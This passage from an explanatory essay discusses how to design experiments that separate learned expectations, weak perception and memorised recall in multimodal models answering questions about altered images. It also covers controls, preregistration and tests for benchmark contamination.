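The creatures provide a baseline. The model gets 12 of every 100 five-legged creatures wrong. If it answers "four" in 9 of those 12 cases (75%), the 80% for dogs is very little evidence of an expectation about dogs. If it answers "four" in only 4 of them (33%), such an expectation is the better explanation. Adding two legs instead of one would also help separate the explanations, because a model that overlooks one leg of a six-legged dog should answer "five" rather than "four".

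Sorting errors into "familiar" and "other" may still be too coarse. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) examined answers about abnormal images paired with false descriptions. Some answers followed common sense, some copied the text, and some were compromises that matched neither. In some cases, the model detected the conflict and gave no definite answer. A compromise would count as an "other" error even though an expectation had influenced it.

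Another useful measurement is the model's accuracy when an accurate description replaces the picture. If its score on five-legged dogs rises from 70% to 95%, it can evidently give an unusual number as its answer. But weak perception and learned expectations both predict this improvement, since the sentence "the dog has five legs" already states the count. A description that lists each leg by its position, without giving the total, would at least require the model to count.

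The text version may also help simply because the model starts writing out its steps, which would have little to do with vision. Sun and colleagues found that models write much less reasoning when a problem comes as a picture. They also classified 5,245 errors and found that calculation errors made up a larger share when the input was an image, while the shares of reasoning and factual errors hardly changed.

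Some failures remain even when a model passes separate tests of perception and reasoning. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents 926 geometry problems, each with a diagram and an equivalent text description. Each problem also has about seven short questions that check whether the model can read individual facts in the diagram, such as the size of a marked angle. Sometimes a model answered the short questions correctly and solved the text version but still failed the problem with the diagram.

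As reinforcement learning reduced the other errors, this kind made up a growing share of those that remained. The researchers note that these errors may include trouble finding the relevant part of the diagram, which the short questions don't fully test. Most of the models were small open ones, so the share may differ in current systems.

Neither measurement is decisive alone, but together they narrow down the explanation for errors on altered pictures:

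| | Most errors are the familiar answer | Errors spread over several answers |
|---|---|---|
| **The description restores accuracy** | A learned expectation, or a guess by a model that can't make out the detail | Weak perception |
| **The description doesn't help** | An expectation or stored answer that also overrides text | Faulty reasoning or a faulty question |

The unfamiliar subjects help explain the ambiguous top-left cell. A model that scores 88% on unfamiliar five-legged creatures can usually count five legs, so an inability to count probably doesn't explain its errors on equally clear images of dogs.

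### Controls

People should solve every version of every question without seeing the answer key. In Humanity's First Exam, human solvers answered only the originals, so their answers couldn't reveal flaws in the other versions. Human solvers aren't enough to find every flaw even in the originals. A reviewer attributed 244 of their 248 wrong answers to human error rather than to the question, but the later audit by Kelly and colleagues removed 115 families.

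Wang and colleagues had two annotators label each familiar-subject image without knowing the intended answer, and kept the image only if both gave that answer. Checkers also need to confirm that each edit meant to change the answer does so, because about a tenth of the number changes in the arithmetic study left the answer the same.

The researcher also has to confirm that the model knows the familiar subjects, as Vo and colleagues did with unaltered pictures.

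Matching difficulty means matching the true count, the size of the altered part, how much of it is hidden, and how the picture was made. Wang and colleagues made the ordinary and altered pictures with the same image generator, so that an artificial look wouldn't distinguish them. Human accuracy can't confirm the match, because across 19 types of task in Humanity's First Exam, the types that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (a rank correlation of −0.64).

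The model needs to answer each version of the question several times, including the unchanged one, at the settings people normally use. The repeated answers to the unchanged question provide a baseline for random variation. In the experiment with randomly assigned leaks, Singh collected 16 answers per task from each copy of the model. The copies received the answer options in the same orders and used the same random seeds, so neither favoured one copy.

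More attempts and more versions are no substitute for more families. If each family has m versions and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, then N questions provide about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. For the twelve best models in Humanity's First Exam, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20. The 544 prompts are therefore worth about 340 to 430 independent ones. The analysis should resample whole families or use a mixed-effects model that allows for the correlation.

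The researcher should commit to predictions before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could easily try several prompts and picture styles and report only the one that makes models look fragile, or robust. Ordinary preregistration, where researchers publish their plan in advance, gives little protection against this because anyone can test a released model before registering.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks where no real effect existed. Seven set-ups had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on the next model.

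The plan for the crossed experiment should specify the exact prompts, the number of attempts, how to treat refusals, how to choose the model, and which results would count for or against each explanation. A newer model may have better vision, so a different result doesn't prove that the earlier finding was wrong. It is safer to predict a pattern, such as a larger drop for dogs than for creatures, than a particular score.

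### What closed training data prevents

The crossed design works on commercial models because it needs only their answers. Recall is harder to test, since outsiders don't know which questions a model saw in training.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the data that different contamination tests require. Comparing scores on leaked and clean questions requires knowing which questions leaked. Checking whether accuracy falls after a paraphrase requires only access to the model, as does asking the model to fill in a hidden part of the question. The paraphrase test can miss a leak, as it would have in Singh's experiment.

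Tests based on a model's probabilities are no more reliable. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that these tests can give weak signals in modern models and that small changes in wording can affect the results.

Newly written matched questions avoid these problems, but they may differ in difficulty from the published ones. Questions that a benchmark's makers keep private allow a better comparison over time. Future models may train on the 28 public families of Humanity's First Exam, but not on the private ones. One could then calculate

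effect of publication = (public − private score for later models) − (public − private score for earlier models)

A fixed difference in difficulty largely cancels out. But a score of 80% on 28 families has a margin of error of about 15 points, so only a large leak would be detectable. Kelly and colleagues also chose the public families partly for how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, so scores on those families may rise faster as models improve, even without a leak.

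Researchers can search open training data directly for a test question, though they can miss translations and reworded copies. If they also control the training, they can decide which questions the model is trained on. *LogitTrace* (2025) studies the signs of memorisation by deliberately including test questions in the training data.

The most realistic version of the experiment adds test questions during pretraining. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier experiments of this kind, in which adding the questions raised test scores more when the models were larger or the questions were repeated more often. The main obstacle is cost, which is why Park and colleagues used only fine-tuning.

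A researcher who controls training could add recall as a factor in the crossed design. Two copies of a model would each train on a different half of the questions, as in Singh's experiment, and then answer every question in its original and altered versions. If recall matters, the copy that saw a question should do better on the original and give the old answer more often when the picture changes. If the errors come only from expectations both copies already had, seeing the question should make no difference.

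The same approach could create a learned expectation on purpose. One copy would train on pictures and captions of an invented creature that always has four legs, and the other on the same creature with varying numbers of legs. Both would then count the legs in new pictures of the creature with five legs. The second copy might do better only because its training gave it more practice at counting, so both would also count the legs of another invented creature that neither had seen. If they did equally well on that creature, but the first copy answered "four" more often for the trained one, its learned expectation would be the likely cause.
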